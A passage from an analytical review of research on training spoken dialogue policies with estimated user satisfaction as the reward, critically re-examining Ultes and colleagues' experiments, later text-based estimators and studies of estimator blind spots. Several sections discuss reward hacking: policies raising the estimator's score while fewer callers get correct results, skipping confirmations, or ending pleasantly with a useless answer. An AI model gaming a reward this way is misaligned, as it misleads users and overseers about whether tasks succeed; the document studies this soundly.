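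The random strategy's performance casts doubt on the idea that adapting to IQ was what helped. Completion was 20 percentage points higher with the random strategy than with the best fixed one, and another 5 points higher with the adaptive strategy. Ultes and colleagues concede that, to some extent, the simulated user may respond better to varied prompts. With thousands of calls per strategy, the extra 5 points are unlikely to be chance. But average IQ differed by only 0.03 between the random and adaptive strategies, too little for a caller to notice.

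### Final IQ as a test of success

Ultes and colleagues then tested whether the final IQ estimate could be used to tell if a call had succeeded, which would allow training on real callers. They pooled the calls from all five strategies and compared success with final IQ at each call length. Among calls of nine exchanges, 94% of those that ended with an IQ of 4 had succeeded, against 37% of those that ended with a 3. None of the 527 calls that ended with a 1 or a 2 had succeeded.

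The simplest test labels a call successful if its final IQ is at least 4 and failed otherwise. Of the calls it labelled successful, 86.3% had succeeded, and of those it labelled failed, 82.6% had failed. The mean of these two precisions is 84.5%, which the group later cited as the precision of IQ on this task. Recall for successful calls was only 59.5%, so the test would have counted about two in five of them as failures. It labelled fewer than 5% of the failed calls successful.

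Requiring a 5 for success would not have made the test more reliable. Only about 0.6% of calls ended on a 5, and more than half of those had failed, perhaps because some callers gave up before the estimate had come down from its high starting value. Ultes and colleagues preferred two thresholds, counting a 4 or 5 as success and a 1 as failure, and leaving out the calls in between. This raises the mean precision to 92.9% but discards 36% of the calls, so training would need 56% more dialogues.

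About a third of the pooled calls in this simulation succeeded. Of the failed calls, less than 1% gave wrong bus times, and the simulated user abandoned the rest. All these figures depend on that mix of failures, so the 84.5% measures how well IQ separates finished calls from abandoned ones. Detecting a smooth call that gave a wrong answer is harder, and there were almost no such calls to test it on.

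The calls also came from hand-written strategies that nobody had optimised to raise the estimate. Ultes and colleagues wrote that they did not know how a learned policy would behave if some failed calls counted as successes, and that finding out would require a reinforcement learning study.

### Twenty points for a final score of 4

Miehle (2015), in *IQ-adaptive Statistical Dialogue Management using Gaussian Processes*, a master's thesis that Ultes supervised, trained policies with and without IQ and compared their success, length and final IQ. The published experiment came in 2017. Ultes, Miehle and Minker, in *On the Applicability of a User Satisfaction-based Reward for Dialogue Policy Learning*, turned the threshold of 4 into a reward:

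R = −T + 20 if the final estimated IQ is at least 4, and R = −T otherwise,

where T is again the number of turns. This is the task-success reward with the IQ estimate in place of the check against the caller's goal. A 12-turn call that ends on a 4 earns 8 points, and the same call ending on a 3 earns −12. Below the threshold the score makes no difference, so a policy gets no credit for turning an awful call into a mediocre one.

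The trial used the same bus domain as before, with a simulated user trained on 1,275 real Let's Go dialogues. The SVM with 16 features estimated IQ. The policy chose general moves, and a heuristic filled in their details. The 2017 paper doesn't name the learning algorithm, but judging from Miehle's thesis, it probably used Gaussian processes. For each reward, Ultes and colleagues trained five policies on 1,000 dialogues each. The table gives averages over the last 200 dialogues of each run, with confidence intervals.

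| Reward used in training | Task success rate | Average length | Average estimated IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final IQ of at least 4 | 56.3% (±11.8) | 13.3 (±0.9) | 2.0 (±0.5) |
| Task success | 45.4% (±9.5) | 14.2 (±1.4) | 1.5 (±0.5) |

Oddly, the policies trained for task success succeeded less often than those trained on IQ. Ultes and colleagues call the difference statistically insignificant, and it may well be noise. But the baseline looks weak in any case. If the average length includes failed calls, the task-success policies averaged about −14.2 + 0.454 × 20 = −5.1 points per call. By the same formula, the policies trained on IQ would have averaged −13.3 + 0.563 × 20 = −2.0. A system that failed every call after five turns, the shortest the simulator allowed, would have averaged −5, so the baseline policies did no better than that on their own reward.

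More training might not have helped much, since the learning curves had mostly flattened by the last 200 dialogues. If the policies were still trying out uncertain actions at that stage, this would have lowered both success rates. The hand-written adaptive rules of 2015 had given correct bus times in about 54% of simulated calls, so neither reward had clearly produced a better policy than those rules.

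The average IQ of 2.0 was also far below the 4 that earned the bonus. On the corpus's scale, a 2 means "strongly unsatisfied". A call rated 4 or 5 is at least three points above the bottom of the scale, so with an average of 2.0, at most about a third of the calls could have earned the bonus. Since 56% of calls succeeded, the policies trained on IQ must have missed the bonus in at least roughly two in five successful calls. That is about the share one would expect from the 2015 recall figure.

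### Two expectations

Ultes and colleagues expected a policy trained on satisfaction to succeed about as often as one trained on task success, because a caller whose call fails will not be satisfied. They also expected the policy trained on task success to produce lower satisfaction. They concluded that the results "clearly met" both expectations and that IQ is suitable for policy learning.

The paper does not define how close the success rates had to be to count as similar. Combining the two intervals gives a difference of 10.9 percentage points, plus or minus about 15. With that much noise, even if the policies trained on IQ had succeeded in only 31% of calls, 14 points below the baseline, the difference would not have been statistically significant. A fair test would have fixed a margin beforehand, say 5 points, and used enough training runs to tell whether the true difference was within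 it.

Success did not collapse, which is the most useful result of the experiment. A collapse would have refuted the first expectation, and it could have happened if the policy had found a way to earn the bonus without giving out any bus times. The result would be more reassuring in a domain where systems often finish a call with the wrong answer. If completed calls were as reliably correct here as in 2015, a policy that got callers to the end of the call nearly always succeeded.

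On the second expectation, the gap in IQ is 0.5, plus or minus about 0.7. Ultes and colleagues counted this as confirmation, although relative to its noise it is no larger than the gap in success that they dismissed as insignificant. Some of the IQ gap may also come from the difference in success rate. The 2015 figures imply that successful calls ended with an average IQ of about 3.4 and failed calls with about 1.5. At those values, 11 more successes per 100 calls would raise average IQ by 0.2 even if no successful call became more pleasant.

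The same SVM supplied the reward and the IQ scores in the table. A policy trained to raise an estimator's output should score higher on that estimator if training works at all, so the second expectation would probably have been met unless the policy failed to learn. Ratings from human callers could have tested it independently of the SVM, and Ultes and colleagues acknowledge that measuring the effect on satisfaction requires experiments with real users.

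## One estimator, other domains and paid callers

Ultes and colleagues ran the experiment with real callers in a follow-up the same year, *Domain-independent User Satisfaction Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Learning*. They also replaced the all-or-nothing reward and tested whether an estimator trained on ratings of Pittsburgh bus calls could be used to train a system to help people find restaurants, hotels and laptops.

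### Five points for each step of quality

The new reward was

R_IQ = −T + 5(iq − 1),

where T is the number of turns and iq is the estimator's rating after the last exchange. A final rating of 1 earns nothing and a 5 earns 20 points, the same as the bonus for a successful call under the task-success reward. Unlike the all-or-nothing reward, the new formula also gives credit below a 4. Lifting a call from a 1 to a 3 earns ten points, so a policy can learn something even while most of its calls still end badly.

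Three invented calls to a restaurant system show how the two rewards differ:

| Call | Turns | Final estimated IQ | Task-success reward | IQ reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth, right restaurant | 5 | 4 | 15 | 10 |
| Laborious, right restaurant | 12 | 2 | 8 | −7 |
| Smooth, wrong restaurant | 5 | 4 | −5 | 10 |

The IQ reward gives the two smooth calls the same score, although one sent the caller to the wrong restaurant. It scores that failed call 17 points above the laborious success, while the task-success reward scores it 13 points below. How much this matters depends on how often smooth calls fail, which almost never happened on the bus simulator. Smooth failures are probably easier to produce in the restaurant domain, because a system that misrecognizes the area can still find a restaurant to recommend.

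One point of IQ adds as much reward as five turns take away. A policy can therefore use up to five extra turns to raise the final rating by one point without reducing its reward, provided that the extra turns don't lower the rating themselves. They may well lower it, because the number of exchanges also affects the estimate. A long call then loses reward through both the turn penalty and the lower rating.

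Under this formula, task success is worth whatever it adds to the final estimate. On the bus simulator, successful calls ended about 1.9 IQ points higher than failed ones, which would make success worth about 9.5 reward points instead of 20. A smooth call with a wrong answer could earn almost the same reward as an equally smooth one with the right answer.

### Bus ratings for hotels and laptops

The estimator was again the SVM trained on the LEGO corpus. Ultes and colleagues used this one model in every new domain: restaurants and hotels in Cambridge, restaurants and hotels in San Francisco, and laptops. They refer to five domains in the text, but their results include a sixth, labelled TV.

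These domains differ from bus information mainly in subject. In each, the caller states constraints and the system searches a database for a match. Let's Go has four constraints, Cambridge restaurants three, Cambridge hotels five, and the San Francisco and laptop domains six each. "Domain-independent" in the title therefore means independent of the subject within one kind of task. The experiment did not test the estimator on, for example, technical support calls, where the system would have to explain steps and wait while the caller tried them.

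Ultes and colleagues trained the policies with GP-SARSA on PyDial's simulated user, at semantic error rates of 0%, 15% and 30%. They trained each policy on 1,000 dialogues and then tested it on 100. They trained three policies per setting, each with a different random seed, so every result is an average over 300 test dialogues.

In the table, the figure before each arrow is for policies trained on task success, and the figure after it is for policies trained on estimated IQ. An asterisk marks a difference that Ultes and colleagues report as statistically significant. The last three rows are plain averages of their figures across all six domains.

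| Domain | Error rate | Task success rate | Average estimated IQ | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge restaurants | 0% | 98% → 98% | 3.88 → 3.96 | 4.37 → 4.34 |
| | 15% | 86% → 85% | 3.51 → 3.76* | 5.21 → 4.93 |
| | 30% | 84% → 76%* | 3.34 → 3.46 | 5.73 → 5.54 |
| Cambridge hotels | 0% | 97% → 96% | 3.02 → 3.32* | 5.74 → 5.79 |
| | 15% | 79% → 66%* | 2.69 → 3.21* | 7.27 → 6.53* |
| | 30% | 62% → 55% | 2.13 → 2.72* | 8.81 → 7.87* |
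| Laptops | 15% | 59% → 63% | 2.12 → 2.97* | 9.04 → 6.72* |
| TV | 0% | 92% → 86%* | 3.08 → 3.42* | 5.84 → 5.76 |
| All six | 0% | 93.2% → 92.5% | 3.11 → 3.42 | 5.82 → 5.59 |
| | 15% | 73.0% → 70.7% | 2.71 → 3.28 | 7.22 → 6.24 |
| | 30% | 59.5% → 55.2% | 2.47 → 2.87 | 8.15 → 7.47 |

The abstract claims higher estimated satisfaction "whilst achieving similar success rates". Without noise, this mostly holds. A policy trained with the estimator, and given no information about the simulated user's goal, found the right Cambridge restaurant 98% of the time, as often as a policy rewarded for doing so. This is an impressive result for an estimator trained on calls about buses.

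Across all 18 combinations of domain and error rate, however, the policies trained on IQ had a lower success rate in 13, a higher one in three and the same one in two. If the two rewards were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur in only about one in 50 experiments. In all four cases where the difference was significant, the policies trained on IQ had the lower success rate. The IQ reward therefore probably lowered the success rate, though by only two or three percentage points on average.

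Estimated IQ rose in all 18 settings, and the rise was significant in 16. Ultes and colleagues note that this is natural, since only these policies were trained with estimated IQ as the reward.

Much of the rise may reflect shorter dialogues. Across the 18 settings, the average estimated IQ of the policies trained on task success has a correlation of −0.97 with their average number of turns. A straight line fitted to those points predicts that shortening the dialogues as much as the other policies did would raise estimated IQ by about 0.2, roughly half of the average gain of 0.43. This estimate is rough and may be too high, because speech errors both lengthen dialogues and lower the ratings. The rest of the gain must have other causes, such as fewer repeated questions.

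The task-success reward also gives credit for shorter dialogues. Multiplying each success rate by 20 and subtracting the number of turns gives an average reward of 8.1 for the policies trained on IQ and 8.0 for those trained on task success, because the IQ policies' shorter dialogues almost exactly offset their lower success rate. In the laptop domain at 15% errors, the policies trained on IQ scored 5.9 on this reward, compared with 2.8 for those trained on task success.

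That should not happen once training has converged, because no policy can score higher on the task-success reward than the policy that is optimal for it. The baseline policies in the laptop domain must still have been far from optimal after 1,000 dialogues. The system may have learned faster from the graded IQ reward in the harder domains. Under the task-success reward, all failed calls of the same length receive the same reward, so a policy that fails most of the time gets little information about what it did right. If this explanation is correct, the baseline might have overtaken the IQ-trained policies with longer training.

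### Losses on a noisy line

Ultes and colleagues write that success "slightly degrades" as the error rate rises. That describes the averages well, where the loss grows from 0.7 to 2.3 and then 4.3 percentage points, but it understates the result for the hotel domain at a 15% error rate, where 13 more callers in 100 didn't get the right result while estimated IQ rose by half a point.

Each group of hotel policies did better on the reward it was trained on, so the policies had not simply failed to learn. Those trained on IQ averaged 4.5 points on the IQ reward and 6.7 on the task-success reward, while those trained on task success averaged 1.2 and 8.5. The IQ-trained policies' higher estimated quality and lower task success are also consistent with gaming the estimator.

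The size of the loss is uncertain. The significance marks in the table are consistent with a test that treats the 300 dialogues as independent, but the dialogues came from only three policies. The 66% average could come from two policies that matched the baseline's 79% and one that got stuck at 40%. When Ultes later reran the hotel domain with the same estimator and error rate, success fell from 96% to 89% and estimated IQ did not rise.

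Ultes and colleagues offer two reasons for the losses. One is that the estimator works less well in domains that differ more from Let's Go. If the number of constraints measures that difference, the table gives this explanation little support. Cambridge hotels have only one more constraint than Let's Go, but success there fell the most, by seven percentage points on average over the three error rates. San Francisco restaurants and laptops have two more than Let's Go, and success there rose by about one point on average. Domains can differ in other ways, but the only other measure the paper gives is the size of the database.

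Their other reason is more convincing. On a bad line, the system often fails to understand the caller, so the call gets a poor rating even if the caller ends up with the right hotel. This brings the ratings of successful and failed calls closer together, which makes the reward a weaker signal of success.

Suppose that successful calls on a bad line end with a rating of 3 and failed ones with a 2. Success then adds five points to the reward instead of 20. Ignoring any direct effect on the rating, an extra confirming question would increase the expected reward only if it raised the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points, compared with five under the task-success reward. Many useful questions fall between those two thresholds. A policy trained on IQ would learn to skip them on bad lines, where confirmation matters most.

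In the TV domain, success fell from 92% to 86% without any speech errors, so noise can't explain the drop. This is the only significant loss without speech errors, and the text doesn't discuss it. The text describes success rates as "very similar" only for the four restaurant and hotel domains.

### Mixing the two rewards

Ultes and colleagues suggested combining success and satisfaction in one reward as a possible remedy. Ultes and Maier (2021), in *Blending Task Success and User Satisfaction*, tried this four years later. Their reward was

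R = 20w·s + 5(1 − w)(iq − 1) − T,

where s is 1 for a successful dialogue and 0 otherwise, and w sets the weight of success. With w = 1 this is the task-success reward, and with w = 0 it is the IQ reward.

Ultes and Maier already knew that success under the IQ reward also fell when users were less cooperative, so they tested the blend in the Cambridge restaurant domain with a 15% error rate and a simulated user who volunteered less information. They trained five policies on 3,000 dialogues each, using a method that lets one policy serve every weighting, and tested each weighting on 200 dialogues per policy.

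| Weight of success (w) | Task success rate | Average estimated IQ | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (IQ only) | 78% | 2.58 | 7.65 |
| 0.3 | 83% | 2.50 | 7.89 |
| 0.6 | 88% | 2.34 | 7.48 |
| 1 (success only) | 90% | 1.96 | 7.48 |

Using the IQ reward alone lowered success by 12 percentage points, compared with one point in the 2017 experiment in the same domain and at the same error rate. The less cooperative user may not account for the whole difference, because the amount of training and other parts of the setting had also changed. But the good result for Cambridge restaurants in 2017 evidently depended on conditions that aren't guaranteed in a telephone service.

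The blended reward recovered most of the lost success. At w = 0.6, the weighting that Ultes and Maier recommend, success was two points below the maximum, and estimated IQ was 0.38 higher than when success alone was the reward.

In a stricter version, a failed dialogue earns no quality bonus. At w = 0.6, this version had the same success rate of 88% and a higher estimated IQ of 2.54. With w = 0, success was still only 80%, because a successful call that the estimator rates 1 earns no bonus either, so the policy gains little from making a difficult call succeed.

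Both versions require information about whether the call succeeded, so a system that learns from calls by the public would also need a success estimator.

### What the ratings cost

Ultes and colleagues acknowledge that IQ labels take more work to collect than success labels, but they point out that 200 annotated dialogues were enough for several domains, whereas success estimators built on recurrent neural networks typically needed 1,000. Counting dialogues makes their method look slightly better than it should, because three raters scored 4,885 exchanges, giving 14,655 ratings, while a success estimator can be trained with one yes-or-no label per dialogue.

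The main saving comes from reusing the ratings. Vandyke and colleagues had already trained a success estimator on Cambridge restaurants and applied it to other domains with comparable results. However, its designers had to fix the maximum number of slots (items a caller can specify, such as area or price) in advance. The IQ estimator has no such limit because none of its features refer to slots.

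### Callers from Mechanical Turk

For the experiment with people, Ultes and colleagues returned to the Cambridge restaurant domain. They recruited callers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and trained policies directly on the calls. At the end of each call, the caller answered yes or no to "Have you found all the information you were looking for?" and rated their satisfaction with the interaction from 1 (extremely unsatisfied) to 6 (very satisfied).

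This allowed a comparison of three rewards. The task-success reward used the caller's yes or no, with the same filter for inconsistent answers as in the earlier trial by Gašić, Breslin and colleagues. The IQ reward used the estimator trained on bus calls. The third reward put the caller's own satisfaction rating, US, into the same formula:

R_US = −T + 5(US − 1).

A caller's rating of 4, "generally ok", gave the system a reward of 15 before the turn penalty, the same as an estimated IQ of 4. The callers' scale had six points, so the highest rating gave a reward of 25, compared with 20 for the highest estimated IQ.

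Ultes and colleagues trained two policies with each reward, although one sentence in the paper mentions three trials. They plotted success, estimated IQ and caller satisfaction, each averaged over the previous 120 training calls. They report that the policies trained on IQ reached the same success rate as those trained on task success, with higher estimated IQ, slightly higher caller satisfaction and less repetition. The policies trained on the callers' own ratings also had a similar success rate and slightly higher satisfaction.

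The callers' ratings are the most valuable part of this experiment. In the simulations, a higher estimated IQ meant only that the policy had learned to raise the SVM's output. Here, people who had never seen the LEGO raters' rules rated conversations with a policy trained on that output, and they knew what the system had told them, information the estimator lacked. If the policy had found a crude trick that raised the SVM's output but annoyed callers, satisfaction should have fallen while estimated IQ rose, but there was no sign of this.

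The experiment is weak evidence of an improvement, though. The paper presents the callers' results only as curves and in words, without final figures or significance tests. With two policies per reward and windows of 120 calls, each point on a curve covers 240 calls. At a success rate of 90%, the margin of error on the difference between two rewards would be about five percentage points either way, even if all policies trained with the same reward were equally good. So a success rate described as "the same" could be lower by more than the average loss in the simulations, and the "slightly better" satisfaction could easily be due to chance.

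The curves also show policies that were still learning. GP-SARSA was trying out uncertain actions during these calls, and the policy changed within each window. Ultes and colleagues could have frozen the finished policies and compared them on a fresh set of calls, as they did in simulation. Their printed example calls were made after 365 and 387 training dialogues, so the training runs may also have been much shorter than the 1,000 dialogues used in simulation.

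The choice of domain makes the result even less informative. Cambridge restaurants have the fewest constraints, and in simulation the two rewards differed there by no more than one point of success at error rates up to 15%. A test with hotels would have been much more informative, because in simulation the hotel policies had raised estimated IQ while giving fewer callers the right result. Real callers might have hated those dialogues, or they might have found them pleasant and never noticed that the hotel was wrong, in which case their satisfaction ratings, like the estimated IQ, would not have reflected the error.

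Paid callers differ from ordinary users because they didn't need a restaurant, so a wrong recommendation had no consequences for them. They also answered the question about success just before the one about satisfaction, which may have made the two answers more similar.

The result for the callers' own ratings shows that, at least in an easy domain, a system can learn from asking people how satisfied they are. The estimator's advantage is that it works without ratings from callers. The experiment suggests that it was a usable substitute for asking, but gives no reason to think it was better.

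Later work relied heavily on these calls. Ultes ran no new test with people when he introduced the BiLSTM estimator. He argued that the 2017 experiment had already validated the approach and that a different estimator was unlikely to change the outcome fundamentally. The study of blended rewards also used only simulation, with a human evaluation planned.

*User Satisfaction Reward Estimation Across Domains* (Ultes and Maier, 2021), a journal article, is the longest account of the approach. It combines the newer estimator and the simulated domains with policy learning from real users, and again compares the estimated reward with rewards taken directly from those users. As in 2017, it concludes that the estimated reward leads to higher estimated satisfaction at similar success rates. The real users again talked to the system in only one domain.

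## Do more accurate estimators train better policies?

The BiLSTM with attention reached a UAR of 0.54 on held-out Let's Go calls, compared with 0.44 for the SVM. Ultes then trained policies with each estimator to test whether the more accurate one produced better policies.

The reward formula, learning algorithm, amount of training and domains were the same as in 2017, except that Ultes left out the TV domain. Each figure in the table covers all five domains, a total of 1,500 test dialogues, and each column heading shows the reward used in training.

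| Error rate | Success rate: task success | Success rate: SVM | Success rate: BiLSTM | Turns: task success | Turns: SVM | Turns: BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 5.76 | 5.50 | 5.47 |
| 15% | 92% | 89% | 91% | 7.13 | 7.06 | 6.52 |
| 30% | 83% | 81% | 82% | 8.20 | 8.23 | 7.66 |

The more accurate estimator barely changed the success rate. At a 30% error rate, it added one percentage point, but the margin of error on that difference is nearly three points either way, even if all 1,500 dialogues per reward were independent.

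The results in single domains are similar. Across the 15 combinations of domain and error rate, policies trained with the BiLSTM reward succeeded more often than those trained with the SVM reward in eight, less often in four and equally often in three. Only one of these differences was significant, in Cambridge hotels at 15% errors, where success was 93% with the BiLSTM and 89% with the SVM. In San Francisco restaurants at the same error rate, success with the BiLSTM was 84%, lower than the 88% with the SVM and significantly lower than the 90% with the task-success reward. Ultes therefore slightly overstates the results in saying that the BiLSTM reward did at least as well as the SVM reward in all experiments.

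The evidence for shorter dialogues is more convincing. Policies trained on the BiLSTM needed fewer turns than those trained on the SVM in 13 of the 15 settings, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, although only three of the differences were significant on their own. The significance marks for the pooled lengths at 30% errors are unreliable because they label the difference between 8.20 and 8.23 turns as significant but not the larger one between 8.20 and 7.66. They were probably copied from the laptop row at that error rate, where the same marks make sense.

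To measure the effect of the improvement, one can again score all the policies on the task-success reward. At a 30% error rate, the BiLSTM policies scored 8.7 points and the SVM policies 8.0. At 15%, they scored 11.7 and 10.7, and without errors both scored 14.1. The ten-point improvement in UAR was therefore worth at most about one turn per call when there were errors, and made no difference without them.

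This experiment could hardly have shown a large gain in success, though, because the SVM policies were already within three points of the policies trained on task success. The baselines had also become much stronger since 2017. In the laptop domain at 15% errors, policies trained on task success now succeeded in 89% of calls, up from 59%. A harder domain might have separated the two estimators more clearly. The calls may also have differed in how pleasant they were, but Ultes rated each group of IQ-trained policies only with the estimator used to train it, so the estimated IQ figures don't show whether they did.

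The simulated calls may have been too short for the BiLSTM's strengths to matter. The BiLSTM learns how events early in a call affect later ratings, which should help most in long calls like those in the LEGO corpus. The simulated calls lasted five to ten turns, and the SVM's window of three exchanges covers half of a six-turn call.

### An estimator that reads the words

Both of Ultes's estimators depend on the speech recogniser's confidence scores and rejections. Commercial recognition services typically return only the best transcription, and a text chatbot has no recogniser. In *Is the User Enjoying the Conversation?*, Rojas-Barahona (2021) therefore trained an estimator on only the words of the dialogue.

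The estimator is a hierarchical network of gated recurrent units (GRUs), which are similar to LSTMs but simpler. It represents each word as 300 numbers from a model that gives similar numbers to words with similar uses. The lower part of the network processes the words of each turn forwards and backwards, and an attention mechanism combines the results into one vector. The upper part processes the turn vectors in order and predicts the interaction quality (IQ) score.

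On whole calls held out from training, the GRU network reached a UAR of 0.55 and a rank correlation of 0.83 with the raters' scores, compared with 0.54 and 0.81 for Ultes's BiLSTM. The BiLSTM's figures come from Ultes's paper, which used 200 calls, whereas the GRU network had 400. The differences are small, so the safest reading is that the words predicted the scores about as well as the recogniser's features did. Several transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, did worse, and the best reached 0.47. The longest call had 6,590 tokens (words or parts of words), more than the transformers could process in the available memory.

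Rojas-Barahona then used the GRU network in the same reward formula, with the same learning algorithm and amount of training. Because PyDial's simulator works with dialogue acts, the experiment needed templates to turn the user's and the system's acts into sentences. The experiment also had no speech errors, since PyDial's error model does not change the wording. The bus domain had two versions, one with the usual four constraints and one that added the neighbourhoods of the departure and arrival stops.

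| Domain | Constraints | Success rate, task-success reward | Success rate, IQ reward from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let's Go | 4 | 99% (±1.4) | 99% (±2.1) |
| Let's Go | 6 | 81% (±7.8) | 97% (±4.0) |
| Cambridge restaurants | 3 | 99% (±1.8) | 44% (±25.7) |

In the harder bus domain, the policies trained on estimated quality succeeded far more often than those trained on task success, and in fewer turns (8.9 against 11). They would have earned 10.5 points under the task-success reward, while the policies trained on that reward earned 5.2. As in the laptop domain in 2017, the policies trained on task success must have been far from finished learning, and the others probably learned faster from the graded IQ reward.

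Rojas-Barahona did not train a policy on a feature-based estimator in this domain, so it is unclear how much the words contributed. Either of Ultes's estimators might have done just as well. Each reward also had only three runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations across runs, the 16-point gap is right at the usual threshold for significance.

### From buses to restaurants

Rojas-Barahona calls the Cambridge restaurant experiments preliminary, but the failure is too large to dismiss easily. Cambridge restaurants was the easiest of the domains Ultes and colleagues had used. Without speech errors, policies trained with the SVM had found the right restaurant in 98% of calls in 2017 and 99% in Ultes's later experiment, although the SVM had also learned only from bus calls. The large spread in Rojas-Barahona's result suggests that the runs differed a great deal. For example, success rates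 of 20%, 41% and 71% would give roughly the published figures.

Rojas-Barahona's explanation is that the features, unlike the words, do not depend on the domain. In the bus corpus, the system checks what it has heard by asking "Leaving from DYNAMO. Is this correct?", while a restaurant system might ask whether the caller wants Chinese food. The dialogue manager labels both as confirmations, so a feature-based estimator receives the same input. A text-based estimator trained only on sentences about stops, routes and times has to recognise the second question as a confirmation from its wording.

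The same goes for signs of trouble and success. Let's Go tells struggling callers to use shorter answers, and a network can learn that this sentence goes with low scores and that calls ending with a departure time tend to have gone well. Neither sentence occurs in a restaurant system, and the network's training data doesn't include callers' reactions to an address or a phone number. Word vectors help with near-synonyms, but they don't capture that a phone number can meet one caller's need just as a departure time meets another's.

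Features can also be tied to the old system, though less tightly. A typical restaurant call lasts six exchanges, which is only the start of a typical Let's Go call, so the SVM's exchange count means something different in each. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025), which uses the timing and flow of a conversation to predict satisfaction with language models, similarly notes that absolute timing measures depend on the model.

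The text-based estimator could have failed in two ways, and the success rate doesn't distinguish them. It may have rated bad restaurant calls highly and so taught the policy the wrong behaviour. Or its ratings may have been nearly random or nearly constant and so taught the policy little. Average estimated IQ would have helped to tell these apart, but Rojas-Barahona reports only success and length.

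Even an estimator that gave every call a 3 could train a somewhat helpful policy. The reward would be 10 − T, so the policy could increase it only by ending calls sooner, and PyDial's simulated user normally ends a call once it has what it wanted. Neither Ultes nor Rojas-Barahona trained a policy on the turn penalty alone. Without that baseline, we don't know how much the estimator contributed to the high success under any IQ reward, and the small gain from the SVM to the BiLSTM is even harder to interpret.

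### Back to the weaker model

Ultes had recognized that the temporal patterns learned by the BiLSTM might be too specific to the bus data, which would make the estimator less suitable for other domains. Ultes concluded that the experiments clearly showed this was not the case, but they showed it only for PyDial's usual, fairly cooperative simulated users.

Two years later, Ultes and Maier trained policies on the blended rewards with a simulated user who volunteered less information, and they went back to the SVM. They write that the BiLSTM's performance "degrades drastically" when user behaviour differs more substantially from the training data. They don't give figures or explain how they found this, so we can't tell whether the network's ratings became wrong, the policies trained on it failed, or both. The switch is still some evidence of a problem, since researchers rarely abandon their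 own better-scoring model without a reason. Their journal article from the same year presents a new estimator that outperforms all earlier ones, but its abstract doesn't mention the problem.

The SVM would plausibly handle unfamiliar dialogues better. It is linear, so an unusual number of rejections or questions changes its scores in proportion to a fixed weight. A recurrent network repeatedly applies nonlinear transformations to its inputs, and nothing in training controls its output for sequences unlike those in the training data. The SVM also receives means and counts, which vary little with the order of events. A less cooperative caller forces the system to ask for each item separately, which changes the order of events more than the averages.

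Ultes and Maier support their choice of the SVM by citing its one-point accuracy of 0.89, which comes from the older, leaky test. With whole calls held out, the model they rejected scored higher on this measure, at 0.94 against the SVM's 0.86. Success with these users also fell sharply when the SVM's estimate was the only reward.

### Accuracy on whose dialogues?

All these accuracy figures come from held-out calls to Let's Go, so they measure how well an estimator rates that system's conversations. An estimator used as a reward has to rate the new policy's conversations, which change as the policy learns.

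Suppose an estimator overrates calls in which the system skips a confirmation and names the wrong restaurant, but rates all other calls correctly. If 2% of the old system's calls contain this mistake, the estimator is 98% accurate on held-out calls from that system. A policy trained on the estimator's ratings is rewarded for skipping confirmations and may make this mistake in 30% of its calls. The same estimator is then 70% accurate on the new calls. A larger held-out test set would not reveal the problem, because the extra calls would also come from the old system.

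An estimator's accuracy can drop even without reinforcement learning, as it did when an SVM trained on Let's Go calls from 2006 rated calls from 2007. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) describes a general criticism of learned dialogue metrics, that they are good only at evaluating dialogues similar to their training data.

In *CAUSE*, Abolghasemi, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how satisfaction estimators respond when the system's last reply changes but the rest of the conversation stays the same. They had GPT-4 rewrite that reply in dialogues from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants, so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the reverse. They kept only the dialogues in which human annotators confirmed that the rewrite had worked.

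The comparison included two estimators trained on labelled dialogues, BERT and ASAP, and two general language models, Zephyr and Mistral, that had only a few labelled examples in their prompts. BERT is a standard text classifier, and ASAP also models how satisfaction develops from turn to turn. With two classes, satisfied and dissatisfied, guessing gives a UAR of 50%.

| Estimator | Accuracy, original replies | Accuracy, rewritten replies | UAR, original replies | UAR, rewritten replies |
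|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 95.3% | 3.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| ASAP | 95.0% | 4.2% | 72.4% | 25.0% |
| Zephyr | 73.8% | 89.0% | 56.5% | 91.7% |
| Mistral | 80.1% | 82.3% | 56.3% | 88.3% |

BERT's figures are exactly what a model would get by labelling every dialogue "satisfied", since 811 of the 851 original dialogues had that label and only 19 of the 543 rewritten ones did. It would be useless as a reward because every dialogue would get the same score. The problem is visible even on the original dialogues, where its UAR is 50%, so the result shows the weakness of plain accuracy more than a difficulty with new behaviour.

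ASAP is the more worrying case because it had learned to detect some dissatisfaction. Its accuracy and UAR together imply that it caught 19 of the 40 dissatisfied users in the original dialogues, but only 14 of the 524 in the rewritten ones. The smooth conversation before the last reply may have outweighed the bad reply. If so, a policy trained with ASAP as its reward could learn to converse pleasantly and then give a useless answer.

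The language models did much better on the rewritten replies, but they barely beat guessing on the original ones. The replies that GPT-4 wrote to displease users were probably more obviously bad than the ones that had annoyed real users. The test is also limited as evidence about rewards, because GPT-4 was trying to write bad replies, whereas training would push a policy towards replies that the estimator overrates. Abolghasemi and colleagues found large blind spots, but they trained no policy, so their experiment can't show whether a policy would exploit them.

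An estimator that scores higher than another on held-out dialogues can even score lower on a new kind of task. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma, Chandrasekarasastry and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways to detect bad conversations with Amazon's Alexa. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of bad dialogues a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. On held-out dialogues from uses of Alexa covered in training, judging a dialogue by its last turn scored 0.75 and averaging over all turns scored 0.66. On questions about shopping products, which were not covered in training, the last turn scored 0.31 and the average 0.52. The paper's own model, trained on ratings of whole dialogues, was the best on both sets but still fell from 0.81 to 0.60. The shopping set had only 105 dialogues, so the exact figures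 are uncertain, but the reversal between the two simpler methods is large.

### Errors that matter to a policy

Accuracy also counts all errors equally, but some do no harm in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for policy gradient methods, which train language models by making highly rewarded outputs more probable. If the initial policy almost never produces an output, a wrong reward for it has almost no effect over a limited period of training. The longer the training, the rarer the output must be for this to hold, so the result gives little reassurance about wrong rewards for behaviour that already occurs in 2% of calls.

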